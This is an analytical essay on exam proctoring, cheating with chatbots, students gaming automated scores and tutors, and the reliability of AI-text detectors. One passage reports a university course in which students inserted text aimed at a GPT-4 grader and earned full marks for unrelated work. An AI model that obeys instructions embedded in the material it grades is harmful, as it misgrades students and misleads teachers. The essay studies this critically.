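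Anxious students may have had a problem that the averages in the 2019 study don't show. Across all 631 students, higher anxiety went with slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.17). Among the 44 with remote proctors, the link was stronger (−0.44), and the more anxious half scored about 18 points below the calmer half. The more anxious students also said the proctors made them less comfortable. However, the difference between the correlations fell just short of statistical significance, and the proctored group was very small.

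Students with software proctors also worry that a glance at the wall will make them look like cheats. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, asked 237 students about this. The students had taken their exams with Proctorio, software that records candidates and flags unusual behaviour for later review. Worry about false flags had almost no correlation with exam scores. General anxiety about the proctored exams was associated with lower scores, but the association became small and non-significant once the researchers accounted for how anxious the students usually were about exams.

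Woldeab and Brothen then predicted final exam scores from several measures at once. Earlier exam results, practice attempts and coursework predicted the final well, and adding the anxiety measures didn't improve the prediction. They concluded that neither anxiety nor worry about flags had directly affected the final exam materially. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because Proctorio had also supervised the earlier exams. If anxiety lowers a student's score on all four exams by 5 points, the first three scores already reflect that loss, and an analysis that adjusts for them will find little effect on the fourth. The study also had no unproctored group, and the students who answered the survey had done better in the course than those who didn't. The near-zero correlation for worry about flags is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that adjustment.

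*The fear of big brother* (2022) compares exams with and without online proctoring, using a survey of 1,760 students in 105 courses at one faculty of a Dutch university during the pandemic. Students reported more test anxiety with proctoring, but proctoring did not affect their performance, how hard the exam seemed, or how tempted they felt to cheat. The abstract describes the proctoring only as online, which could mean a person, a recording or software.

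The result for temptation leaves open whether proctoring deterred anyone from cheating, because a student can be just as tempted as before and still decide that the risk is too great. The result for performance is more informative. Less cheating and more anxiety should both lower scores, so they can't have cancelled each other out. In these courses, either both effects were small or something else, such as harder study, offset them. The courses that used proctoring may also have differed from the others in ways that a survey can't fully correct for.

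### What mediation analysis can show

The most direct test of the anxiety explanation so far is a conference poster, *Watching you watching me* (McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin, 2026). The study included 112 students in three online psychology courses, each with two sections. One section had a "virtual proctoring service" for the first exam only, and the other never had proctoring. The abstract doesn't say whether the service used live proctors, recordings or flagging software. Students scored lower with proctoring, even when the exam was open-book. McClure Brenchley and colleagues concluded from a mediation analysis that test anxiety accounted for part of the effect.

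Mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Suppose again that proctored students score 6 points lower. The researcher first estimates that proctoring raises anxiety by, say, half a point on a five-point scale. She then compares students under the same proctoring condition and finds that each extra point of anxiety goes with a score 4 points lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points through anxiety. The other 4 points are the direct effect.

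The first estimate can be reliable because random assignment would show whether proctoring makes students more anxious. The second, of how anxiety affects scores, can't rely on random assignment because nobody assigns students to be anxious. Students who haven't studied tend to be nervous and to score badly, so poor preparation may explain part of the 4 points per unit of anxiety. Students who report their anxiety after an exam may also be reacting to how badly it went.

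Cheating also complicates this analysis. A student who hasn't studied because she planned to look up the answers might panic when she hears about the camera, then fail the exam. Her panic and her low score would both come from losing the chance to cheat, but the analysis would attribute much of the drop in her score to anxiety. The direct effect can't be read as the amount of cheating either, because it includes every effect of proctoring on scores that doesn't come through anxiety.

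A mediation analysis can show that the results fit the anxiety explanation, and it could count against that explanation if proctoring didn't raise anxiety at all. To show that anxiety causes the lower scores, researchers would have to change anxiety separately from proctoring. For instance, they could give a random half of the students practice exams with the proctoring software, which Woldeab and Brothen recommend to build confidence, and see whether the gap between proctored and unproctored scores shrinks for that half.

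The open-book result is limited evidence that observation itself lowers scores, because students who are allowed to use their notes can still cheat by asking a friend or a chatbot. The Illinois exams were also open-book, and the researchers there were concerned enough about collaboration to warn students against it before every exam.

### Tasks on which cheating doesn't help

Anxiety and distraction should affect performance on most difficult tasks, while cheating raises scores only where students can look up or write down something useful. This difference can help researchers tell these causes apart without measuring students' feelings.

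A meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues, which combined 49 studies with more than 100,000 test takers, found that scores averaged 0.20 standard deviations higher without proctoring. Scherrer and colleagues explain in their review that the advantage was larger on tasks whose answers are easy to find online. Most of the intelligence test studies they reviewed found no difference, and these largely used reasoning problems that are hard to search for. Anxiety alone could explain this pattern only if being watched interfered with remembering facts but hardly affected reasoning.

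Scherrer and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 226 German adults, who took a long intelligence test at home in 2025. Some tasks tested memory, where participants could cheat by taking notes or photographing the screen. Others tested processing speed, where cheating would only waste time. The researchers randomly assigned participants who were willing to be recorded to one of two groups. They recorded the first group by webcam, with a team member reviewing the recordings later, and did not record the second. People who had refused to be recorded formed a third group.

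The recording had no significant overall effect on performance. The groups' results differed by type of task, with the recorded group scoring slightly lower on memory and slightly higher on reasoning and speed. This is roughly what one would expect if recording prevents a little cheating and does no other harm, but the differences on the individual tasks weren't statistically significant. The recorded group also happened to contain more university graduates (46 percent, against 21 percent of the randomly assigned unrecorded group), which could have hidden a small drop in scores. Participants also received the same pay whatever they scored, whereas an exam that decides whether someone passes a course gives people far more reason both to cheat and to worry.

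ChatGPT's release in late 2022 created a natural experiment because it made cheating easier without changing what it is like to have a proctor. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics system, to compare word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After the release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems in unproctored assessments, but it didn't fall in proctored ones. Anxiety about proctors can't easily explain a drop that began when ChatGPT came out and affected only the questions that chatbots could answer. This comparison measured time instead of scores, but it is good evidence that proctoring keeps some students from using AI.

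The signs of cheating have also changed. In the Washington State exams, slow students would have been the suspicious ones because they may have been looking through a textbook, but a student who copies from a chatbot may finish early.

Together, these results make it likely that less cheating explains a good part of the gap in exams that test knowledge. Anxiety probably explains some of it too, mainly among students who are already anxious about exams. None of the studies supports a particular split between the two, such as 3.6 points and 2.4.

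### Unproctored scores before and after chatbots

Proctoring is easier to justify if unproctored scores are a poor measure of what students have learned. Chan and Ahn examined this using scores from 18 courses at an American university that moved its exams online halfway through the spring 2020 semester because of the pandemic. The courses' roughly 2,000 students took exams in classrooms with human invigilators before the lockdown and unproctored exams at home after it.

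Students who did well in the classroom also tended to do well at home, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sets of scores. A correlation close to 1 wasn't realistic, because the later exams covered different material. Even in semesters with only classroom exams, the correlation between first-half and second-half scores was 0.74. Chan and Ahn also checked whether weak students had caught up with strong ones at home, as they would if the weak ones had cheated more and gained from it. They found no sign of this and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective.

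In *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, Newton (2023) objected that scores in Chan and Ahn's supplementary data rose by 0.4 standard deviations in the online exams, and by 0.7 in multiple-choice ones. He thought cheating was the simplest explanation, and cited his review of surveys, in which roughly a quarter of students admitted to cheating in online exams and the share doubled during lockdown.

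Both sides' numbers can be correct, because a correlation depends on whether students keep roughly the same order, not on how high their scores are. If everyone gained 10 points from the textbook, the average would rise by 10 and the correlation wouldn't change. Chan and Ahn argue that the order matters more, since a teacher can raise the grade boundaries or set harder questions. This works if cheating is spread evenly, but if an honest student's classmates all had help, stricter boundaries would lower her grade too.

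Chan and Ahn thought that cheating might not have helped much because a student who hasn't studied doesn't know where to look in a textbook or what to search for. That explanation was reasonable in 2020, but a capable chatbot can now often answer the question as written. They acknowledged this problem in 2023 and advised teachers to move away from questions that test memory.

Later evidence suggests that unproctored scores have become less informative. *Unmonitored Online Exams* compared two groups in a personality psychology course who had taken identical classroom exams during the semester. The 153 students in spring 2022 took their final in person, and the 160 in spring 2023 took theirs online without monitoring. The online group scored higher, but its scores correlated only weakly with its earlier exam results, while the in-person group's correlated strongly. The online final took place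 a few months after ChatGPT appeared, though the study can't show whether students used it or searched the web.

*Argus* (2026) scored students' homework, which they also do unsupervised, for signs of AI use and compared these scores with their exam results. In spring 2020, before AI tools were common, the correlation was weakly positive (0.16), and in 2022 and 2023 it was close to zero. By the midterms of spring 2026 it was about −0.52, so the students whose homework showed the most signs of AI use tended to do worst in exams. Perhaps they learned less because a chatbot did their homework, or perhaps students who were already struggling used it more. In either case, weaker students now seem to rely more on AI, the pattern Chan and Ahn looked for in 2020 and didn't find.

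In 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave his 86 students a take-home exam, and they averaged 96 percent. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, the usual average is between 65 and 80, and ChatGPT gave him answers nearly identical to his students'. He then made the class take the final in person, and the average was 48 percent. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* reports a correlation of 0.06 between students' scores on the two exams for the course, compared with Chan and Ahn's 0.59.

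Cheating probably doesn't explain all 48 points of that fall. eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50%* (2026) notes that the course normally had no more than 30 students, and probably attracted so many more because Serrano had announced take-home exams. The class may therefore have included many people who would never have chosen a course with a classroom exam. They may also have prepared expecting to have their notes during the final. Serrano had originally switched to take-home exams after a gunman killed two people on the campus, so some students may have found an exam room stressful. Cheating may not explain the low correlation either, because when nearly everyone scores close to 96, the small differences that remain are mostly chance and can't predict much. But a take-home exam that gives almost everyone the same mark doesn't show the teacher who understood the material, whether or not anyone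 broke the rules.

*Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* found that students with access to the tools scored higher only when they were prepared to use them well. Chan and Ahn make a similar point about textbooks, although preparation is likely to matter less as chatbots need less skill to use. Chan and Ahn's study is still good evidence that unproctored exams worked tolerably well in spring 2020, but it is a poor guide to unproctored exams today, especially those with short questions that a student can paste into a chatbot.

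### A message instead of a camera

In one study of high-stakes exams, mentioned in Scherrer and colleagues' review, a reminder about academic integrity reduced cheating both with and without proctoring. But such reminders may irritate honest students, who can read them as an accusation.

Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026) tried encouragement instead in *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*. They recruited 1,349 adults in the UK through a website for paid research and got complete data from 1,232. Each participant had two minutes to make words from eight jumbled letters, and expected a bonus of up to 25 pence for more and longer words. Solutions were easy to find online. Before starting, most participants saw one of 45 short messages for ten seconds, while a control group saw none. One message told participants that how they tackled the challenge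 was up to them, and others encouraged them to think of past successes or of how their choices fitted the kind of person they were.

In the control group, 33 percent were "full cheaters", meaning that the researchers classed every word they submitted as cheated, compared with 19 percent of those who saw a message. The share who didn't cheat at all rose from 53 to 63 percent, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The share who cheated on some words went from 14 to 17 percent. The messages clearly reduced full cheating, but it is less certain that they reduced the number of cheaters. They didn't lower scores or make the task less pleasant. Honest participants scored somewhat higher with a message, though this could be chance.

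The control group had only 73 people, so its 33 percent is about 24 participants, and they were shown nothing in place of a message. Messages based on very different psychological theories worked about equally well, so their content may hardly have mattered. Any friendly text or a ten-second pause might have had the same effect.

Mukherjee and colleagues inferred cheating from computer logs rather than observing it directly. They looked, for instance, for times when someone left the browser tab or stopped moving the mouse and then quickly entered a run of difficult words. Of the 473 people classed as cheaters, only 4.2 percent admitted it afterwards, even though they knew that admitting it wouldn't affect their pay. Many of the others were probably lying, but some may have been thinking quietly before they typed. The researchers had no independent record for measuring these false positives.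 If people were misclassified equally often in both groups, comparing the groups still has some value.

None of the groups had a proctor, so the experiment can't show whether a message works as well as a camera. Participants had also agreed to be tracked during the task, so even the group without a message knew about some monitoring. They played a two-minute word game for a few pence. A student who might lose her place at university over a final exam has a much stronger reason to cheat, and may have seen the same encouraging message before every test that year. Messages cost almost nothing and, unlike webcams, don't require students to let a stranger see their bedrooms. A university could test how well they work in a real course by randomly assigning students to a message, a proctor, both or neither.

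## Gaming an automated score

Students can raise many automated scores without learning anything or breaking a rule that a proctor could enforce. Gaming a score means raising it without gaining the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure, while cheating means breaking a rule of the assessment. A student who reads answers off a hidden phone is doing both. A student who clicks each option in an online quiz until the program accepts one is gaming the score, but is cheating only if the teacher has forbidden it.

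Some researchers use the word "gaming" more narrowly. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use it only for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, make a similar distinction about the SAT, the American college admission test. Most people accept that companies teach students to guess better by exploiting how SAT questions are built, but they don't accept cheating on the test.

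Gaming also differs from real improvement, where the score rises because the student knows more. One way to tell them apart is to test the same skill in another way. For example, having students plot a graph on paper shows whether they have learned to plot graphs or only how the software reacts.

### Hard cases

A student who has never seen a multiple-choice physics paper may lose marks by misreading the instructions or running out of time, and an hour with practice papers will fix that. Strictly, the definition counts this practice as gaming because it teaches her no physics, but it makes her score a more accurate measure of what she knows. If she then spends twenty hours learning how examiners write wrong answers, her score will be higher than her knowledge justifies, and a school has reason to object.

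*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Supporters of high-stakes tests want three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Koretz lists reallocation, alignment and coaching between those three and cheating, and it is often hard to say whether the middle three give a student anything beyond marks.

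A student who adds an example because it supports her argument has improved her essay. If she pads it with three empty sentences because she thinks the software rewards length, she is gaming the score, though almost certainly within the rules. The online workers who wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for a graduate student may have been doing the same.

Many tutoring programs offer a series of hints, the last of which gives the answer. A student who clicks straight through to it, types it in and moves on is gaming. Another may click just as fast, then work out why the answer is right, and learn something. The two produce nearly the same log, apart from the time they spend on the last hint. (Some students do the opposite and avoid hints they need, which is a form of help avoidance.)

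The last case is a pupil who looks at the screen while thinking about something else. She is gaming if she does it to satisfy an attention tracker, but if she is just daydreaming, the tracker has made a mistake that she did nothing to cause. Baker and colleagues point out in a footnote that if being on task were defined as looking at the screen, even a student who was gaming the software would count as on task. They reject that definition because looking at the screen isn't the student's task.

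### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

A measure can still be a good one after people make it their goal. Students who want a high exam mark often study for it, and the mark then still reflects what they know. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is therefore too strong a claim, because it rules this out. How much worse a measure becomes when people aim for it depends on how they can raise it and how much effort or risk each way involves.

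Hardt and colleagues modelled this as a mathematical game. Their opening example uses studies that found that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the game, one player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so if he would otherwise be rejected, he changes his features whenever he can get accepted at a cost of less than 2.

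Suppose a place at the school is worth £400 to every family, a book costs £10, and the school wants families who own more than 100 books. If it sets the cutoff at 100, families with 65 books will buy enough to pass. A school that expects this can set the cutoff at 140. A family that starts with 100 books would then have to spend £400 to pass, so it doesn't buy any, while a family with 110 spends £300 and gets in. The school again accepts the families it wanted, but many of them had to buy books they didn't need.

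Stricter grade boundaries have the same drawback against padding as against cheating, because they force students who write concisely to pad too. The remedy also relies on gaming the score being equally hard for everyone. A rich family might spend £2,000 on books, and any bar high enough to exclude it would also exclude poorer families who owned more books to begin with.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for learning a nearly optimal rule from examples when costs are like the price of books, where the cost of each state doesn't depend on how someone reached it. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

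Their game treats every response to the rule as a distortion, because Jury wants to classify people as they were before they responded. That makes sense for unread books, but if a school announces an algebra test and a pupil responds by learning algebra, the school should be pleased. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026), which models writers who face AI-text detectors, describes a second line of research that allows for such improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper belongs to this second line.

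### When a scoring rule can reward studying

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a student with a fixed amount of effort to divide between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only a test score and a homework score, and has to choose a rule that turns them into a grade. Each score rises with the effort that goes into it, though each extra bit of effort usually adds less. The student picks the division that gives her the best grade.

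The weight a teacher gives an automated score can determine whether gaming it raises a student's grade more than studying does. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to both her automated essay score and her oral exam mark. An hour spent on surface features, such as longer words and extra paragraphs, adds 5 points to the automated score and nothing to the oral mark. If the automated score has weight w in the final grade and the oral exam has the rest, an hour of study adds 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3 points to the grade whatever the weight, and an hour on surface features adds 5w. Gaming therefore raises her grade more when the automated score counts for more than 60 percent of it. At 50 percent, studying raises her grade more, even though it raises the automated score less.

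Now suppose she can also memorise stock answers for the oral exam, and each hour of memorising adds 6 points to her oral mark and nothing to her essay score. If the automated score has too little weight, memorising raises her overall mark more than studying does. The last column of the table shows the results if memorising adds 10 points an hour instead.

| Weight on automated score | One hour of study | One hour on surface features | One hour memorising (6 points) | One hour memorising (10 points) |
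|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 55% | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 65% | 3.0 | 3.25 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

When memorising adds 6 points, studying is the best strategy if the weight is between 50 and 60 percent. When memorising adds 10 points, studying is never the best strategy, because the weight would have to be at least 70 percent for studying to beat memorising and at most 60 percent for studying to beat surface features.

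Kleinberg and Raghavan explain this as swapping one kind of effort for another. If memorising earns 6 points an hour, the student needs 3/5 of an hour on surface features and 3/6 of an hour memorising to match what an hour of study does for both scores. That takes 1.1 hours, which is longer than studying. If memorising earns 10 points an hour, she needs only 3/5 + 3/10 = 0.9 hours. She can use the remaining six minutes to raise her scores further, so she will never choose to study.

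Their main result is that if the student can't gain by replacing studying with shortcuts, some weighted average of the scores will make studying her best choice. If she can, no rule will, provided that a higher score never lowers her grade. So a teacher who can't find weights that work won't do better with bonuses, cut-offs or a more elaborate formula. He has to change the assessments, either by making the shortcuts slower or by adding a task where they don't help.

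In the paper's numerical example, a unit of studying adds 2 to both the test and homework scores, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test score only and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework score only. Matching one unit of studying would take 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in total. Because that is more than one unit, the two scores can be weighted so that studying is the student's best choice.

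The model assumes that both the student and the teacher know exactly what each kind of effort will earn. *Strategic Classification* and Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper both reject keeping the rule secret, because people can work out much of it from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of model to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their effort affects what it measures, which describes most students better.

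The model also leaves out students who study because they like the subject. Students also differ widely in how much an hour of study raises their scores. If an hour adds only 1 point to each score for a struggling student, gaming helps her more than studying whenever the automated score counts for more than 20 percent. A weighting that keeps most of the class studying can still push the weakest students towards surface features.

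### Fooling the essay grader

Researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants, invited writing experts to try to trick its essay-scoring software, e-rater (*Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. The researchers concluded that software like e-rater may misjudge essays if it is the only scorer in a high-stakes test. In a later summary, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) reported that newer versions of e-rater flag essays like the ones that had caused trouble.

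Les Perelman of MIT took the attack further with the BABEL Generator, a program that writes nonsense essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* explains that scoring software relies on numerical proxies for good writing. Perelman wanted to show that students could put the right proxies into any essay, however incoherent, and get a high score from several scoring programs. ETS researchers responded in 2018 with a way to flag BABEL's essays.

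These demonstrations show what the software would accept from someone determined to fool it, not what students do. Few students facing a real exam would risk handing in nonsense, especially if a person might read it. A milder effect seems more likely. According to a bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers, Herrington and Moran submitted their own work to two scoring programs and worried that students would conclude that surface features matter more than content. A student who believed this might spend her last half hour lengthening sentences instead of checking her argument.

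Language models handle meaning much better than e-rater could in 2001, but they brought a new weakness, because a model may treat part of a student's essay as an instruction. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a course on generative AI at National Taiwan University in which GPT-4 graded six assignments for 1,028 students. Of the 838 students who agreed to share their answers to a survey at the end, 47% said they had tried at least once to manipulate the grader into giving a higher score, typically with text aimed at the model instead of a reader. Some of these attempts earned full marks for work unrelated to the assignment.

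The teachers hadn't banned students from exploiting the weakness because they considered it a proper topic for the course. Gaming the score therefore wasn't cheating, and many students may have tried it out of curiosity. Among electrical engineering and computer science students, 51 percent did it, compared with 27 percent of liberal arts students. I would expect a much lower share in an ordinary history course that forbade it.

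For one assignment, the teachers later asked GPT-4 to look for manipulation, and it flagged about 44 percent of students, the same share that admitted it. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that manipulation is easy to detect afterwards. But equal totals don't prove that GPT-4 flagged the right students, because false positives could have offset the cases it missed. The teachers left all grades unchanged because they hadn't told students about the extra check.

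The course also allowed a simpler kind of gaming. Students ran the grader themselves, up to about 80 times per assignment, and handed in whichever result they liked. GPT-4 didn't always give the same work the same score, and around 150 students commented on this, one comparing it to "spinning a slot machine". If an unchanged essay gets a 9 instead of an 8 one time in ten, a student who runs it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one 9. The teachers could have prevented this by running the grader several times themselves and averaging the scores. They let students run it partly to avoid handling complaints from a thousand students, and students liked this option best in the survey.

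Some students revised their work in response to the grader's comments, as the teachers had hoped, but several found that their scores hardly changed. Students also reported that longer answers scored higher. A grader that rewards length but not revision makes studying less worthwhile relative to padding answers. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn about this situation.

### Getting answers out of a tutor

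Students have gamed teaching software for almost as long as it has existed. In *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on eight years of his own research, Baker traces the first report to 1973, when pupils worked at teletype machines. Before 2004, researchers had separate names for particular tricks, and some called the behaviour as a whole "sleazing", a word they got from a high-school student. Baker held a contest to find a better term.

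In a study published in 2004, 70 pupils in five American middle-school classes used a tutoring program to learn about scatterplots. Two observers went round the room in a fixed order and classified what each pupil did in a 20-second period, watching from the corner of their eye so that pupils wouldn't notice. They counted rapid, systematic guessing and rapid use of hints as gaming. Gaming took up 3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for chatting about other things. The observers saw 24 percent of pupils gaming at least once.

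Baker and colleagues' observations can't really show that only a minority of students game, as they concluded. They observed each pupil about eight times. If every pupil had gamed for 3 percent of the time, eight observations would have caught about 22 percent of them, close to the share they actually caught. Studies that use complete logs find far more. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites one from 2024 in which 94 percent of students gamed the system. The share of activity that counts as gaming also varies with the software. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports around 3 to 10 percent in many studies and 20 to 40 percent in some tutors that lead students through each step with hints.

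Kobler and colleagues analysed 500 conversations between university students and five AI tutors or assistants. Four of the tools were optional tutors designed to guide students with questions and hints, and students mainly sought answers in 66.5 percent of conversations with them. The fifth was an unrestricted assistant in a computer science course that encouraged students to use it for all their coursework, and students mainly sought answers in 92 percent of those conversations.

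Asking for an answer isn't always gaming. One of the tutors was meant for practice with old exam questions, so a student who was sensibly testing herself could seem to be just seeking answers. Nobody graded the conversations, so any score at stake was in a later assignment or exam, which the study didn't measure. The clearest sign of gaming is that students avoided the tutors' guidance. Kobler and colleagues report figures of 49 percent for ignoring it, 21 percent for rephrasing the question to get around it and 18 percent for demanding the answer. These are probably shares of the replies that avoided guidance, because as shares of all replies they would imply about twice the average resistance score that the paper gives.

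Biochemistry students resisted a stricter tutor more than a lenient one. The first tutor they used asked questions but gave them answers when pressed, while the second withheld answers until they showed some understanding. Their resistance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.33. They used the second tutor towards the end of the semester, when they were probably more tired and closer to exams, so the tutor's design may not be the only cause of the increase. Their questions to the second tutor were also rated slightly more exploratory (0.38 compared with 0.33), which suggests that the stricter design helped somewhat despite the resistance.

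Gaming can distort the software's estimates of a student's skills as well as the teacher's. Many tutoring systems use knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's right and wrong answers which skills she has mastered, and choose her exercises based on those estimates. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added simulated gaming to the records of two tutoring systems. The estimates tended to get worse, especially with random guessing, so a student who guesses may be given unsuitable exercises.

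Some tutoring programs count only the first attempt at each step, so that students get no credit for guessing until something works. Baker and colleagues found that a patient student can still finish the course without learning it. The program eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers move slow students on so that they don't fall too far behind.

Developers have begun to test language-model tutors on simulated students who game the system. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) also includes simulated students who do nothing and others who "wheel-spin", which means practising a skill repeatedly without mastering it. Such tests can show how a tutor responds to gaming, but not how much real students do it.

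### Attendance and attention scores

There is much less research on how students game attendance systems and attention trackers, although these look easier to game than tutoring software. An attendance system that detects a phone or a card records only where that object is, so an absent student can be marked present by giving hers to a friend. This is cheating because it creates a false record. A student who comes to class and sleeps is correctly marked present without cheating, even though she learns nothing.

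Students scored by an attention tracker can face the screen with almost no effort, and looking away to think may even lower their score. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the desired effort (thinking) hardly raises the score and the shortcut (facing the screen) is easy, so giving the score more weight in the grade won't produce more thinking. A teacher could still use the score to notice that half the class has stopped paying attention, as long as pupils gain nothing by improving it.

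Kobler and colleagues provide some evidence that measures of engagement can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise them. They scored each conversation for engagement, giving the most weight to the number of turns. Conversations with the unrestricted assistant scored slightly higher than those with the tutors (0.71 compared with 0.69), but only 2 percent were mainly exploratory, compared with 15.5 percent of those with the tutors. A student who sends twenty short demands for answers looks engaged by this measure, so a university that graded students on engagement would reward the wrong ones from the start.

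### Whether gaming causes poor learning

Pupils in the 2004 study took a paper test before and after using the tutor. Those whom observers saw gaming more often tended to score lower on the second test (a correlation of −0.38). Chatting, staring into space and reading magazines had weaker links with that score, none statistically significant. Wasted time alone probably doesn't explain the link between gaming and lower scores, since pupils wasted far more time chatting.

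The pupils who gamed most also knew very little at the start, which might explain their low final scores. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with pupils who started from a similarly low level and never gamed.

| Group | Pupils | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, low score before | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never gamed, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

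A gap of 24 points remained between the first two groups, though with so few pupils it could be chance (p = 0.10). Across the whole sample, gaming still predicted lower final scores after the researchers adjusted for earlier knowledge and general achievement. But the measure of gaming was crude. Observers recorded gaming in three percent of 563 observations, or about 17, and saw 17 pupils doing it, so they probably caught most of them only once, and a single observation could have put a pupil in the top group.

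Another weakness of the comparison is that a test taken beforehand measures what pupils know and is a poor guide to how fast they learn. Two pupils who both start at 7 percent may gain very different amounts from an hour's work. The one who gains less has more reason to game, as in the example above, and would have scored lower at the end even if she had worked honestly. This difference could produce the whole pattern even if gaming did no harm.

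Baker and colleagues offer two explanations. Pupils may game on the steps they find hardest, so that even a little gaming removes the practice they most need. Or gaming may be a sign that a pupil cares more about finishing than understanding, and so learns less all the time. They doubt that boredom is the cause, because the pupils who gamed most spent about as much of their time on other distractions as everyone else (15 percent, compared with 14).

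Zhang and colleagues asked ten university students to think aloud while using a chemistry tutor, and split the logs into stretches of eight actions. Students said an average of 105 words in stretches with gaming, compared with 74 in those without. They were also more likely to take in information and notice mistakes when gaming, but less likely to plan. Zhang and colleagues see this as support for an earlier description of gaming as "self-regulated non-learning", in which students actively manage their work towards some goal other than learning, rather than simply being lazy. The method may explain part of the result, though, because heavy use of hints is one of the signs used to identify gaming, and reading a hint aloud adds to the word count and counts as taking in information.

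The design of the software may affect gaming more than students' traits do. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56 percent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as traits like interest in mathematics. That study searched 79 differences between lessons, and a search that wide can find a strong pattern partly by luck. If the result is right, some gaming is a reasonable reaction to unhelpful hints.

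The evidence supports influence in both directions between gaming and poor learning. Struggling students game more, and skipping the hardest steps probably hurts their learning, but these studies can't show how much of the gap in scores is due to gaming. A better study would randomly assign half the students to a tutor that is harder to game and then give everyone a paper test. By 2004, designers had tried removing the hint that gives the answer or making students wait between hints, but Baker and colleagues wrote that year that no one had conclusively shown the effects. Such changes can also hurt students who use hints well. Zhang and colleagues report that messages discouraging gaming have since reduced it, but students who stop gaming may still not learn.

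In real classrooms, Baker writes, students who are told to stop gaming usually start again as soon as the teacher walks away. He recalls a colleague who saw no point in studying gaming because students in her laboratory stopped when she told them to. Software could watch students all the time, and the 2004 paper suggests an "effort meter" that would show when a student is gaming and that teachers could use in their grading. The paper concedes that this would reward students for trying to learn, or at least for behaving in ways the software counted as trying.

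## How AI-text detectors change the way students write

AI-text detectors score writing on its wording, so even a student who wrote every sentence herself can game them by rewording a few to lower her score. Whether she has good reason to do so depends on how often detectors flag honest work and how her teacher responds to a flag.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes detectors that measure how predictable the wording is, and newer ones that make more elaborate comparisons, such as between the probabilities that two different models assign to the same passage. Classifiers, which are detectors that learn from collections of human and machine writing, may pick up on style as well as origin. A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the matching passage, as the University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors* points out, but all AI-text detectors give only a probability, which nobody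 can check against a source. A student can't easily rebut that number, so it is safer for her to avoid getting a high one.

### How often detectors flag honest work

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on the abstracts of 642 published papers, 306 from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. A language model then produced three more versions of each abstract. For the first, the lightest edit, the model saw only the abstract and was asked to improve its prose. For the second, it edited the abstract but could also read the article. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. A text counted as flagged if the detector scored it at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

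| Share of texts flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Light edit by AI | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| AI edit with the article as context | 80% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| New abstract by AI | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |

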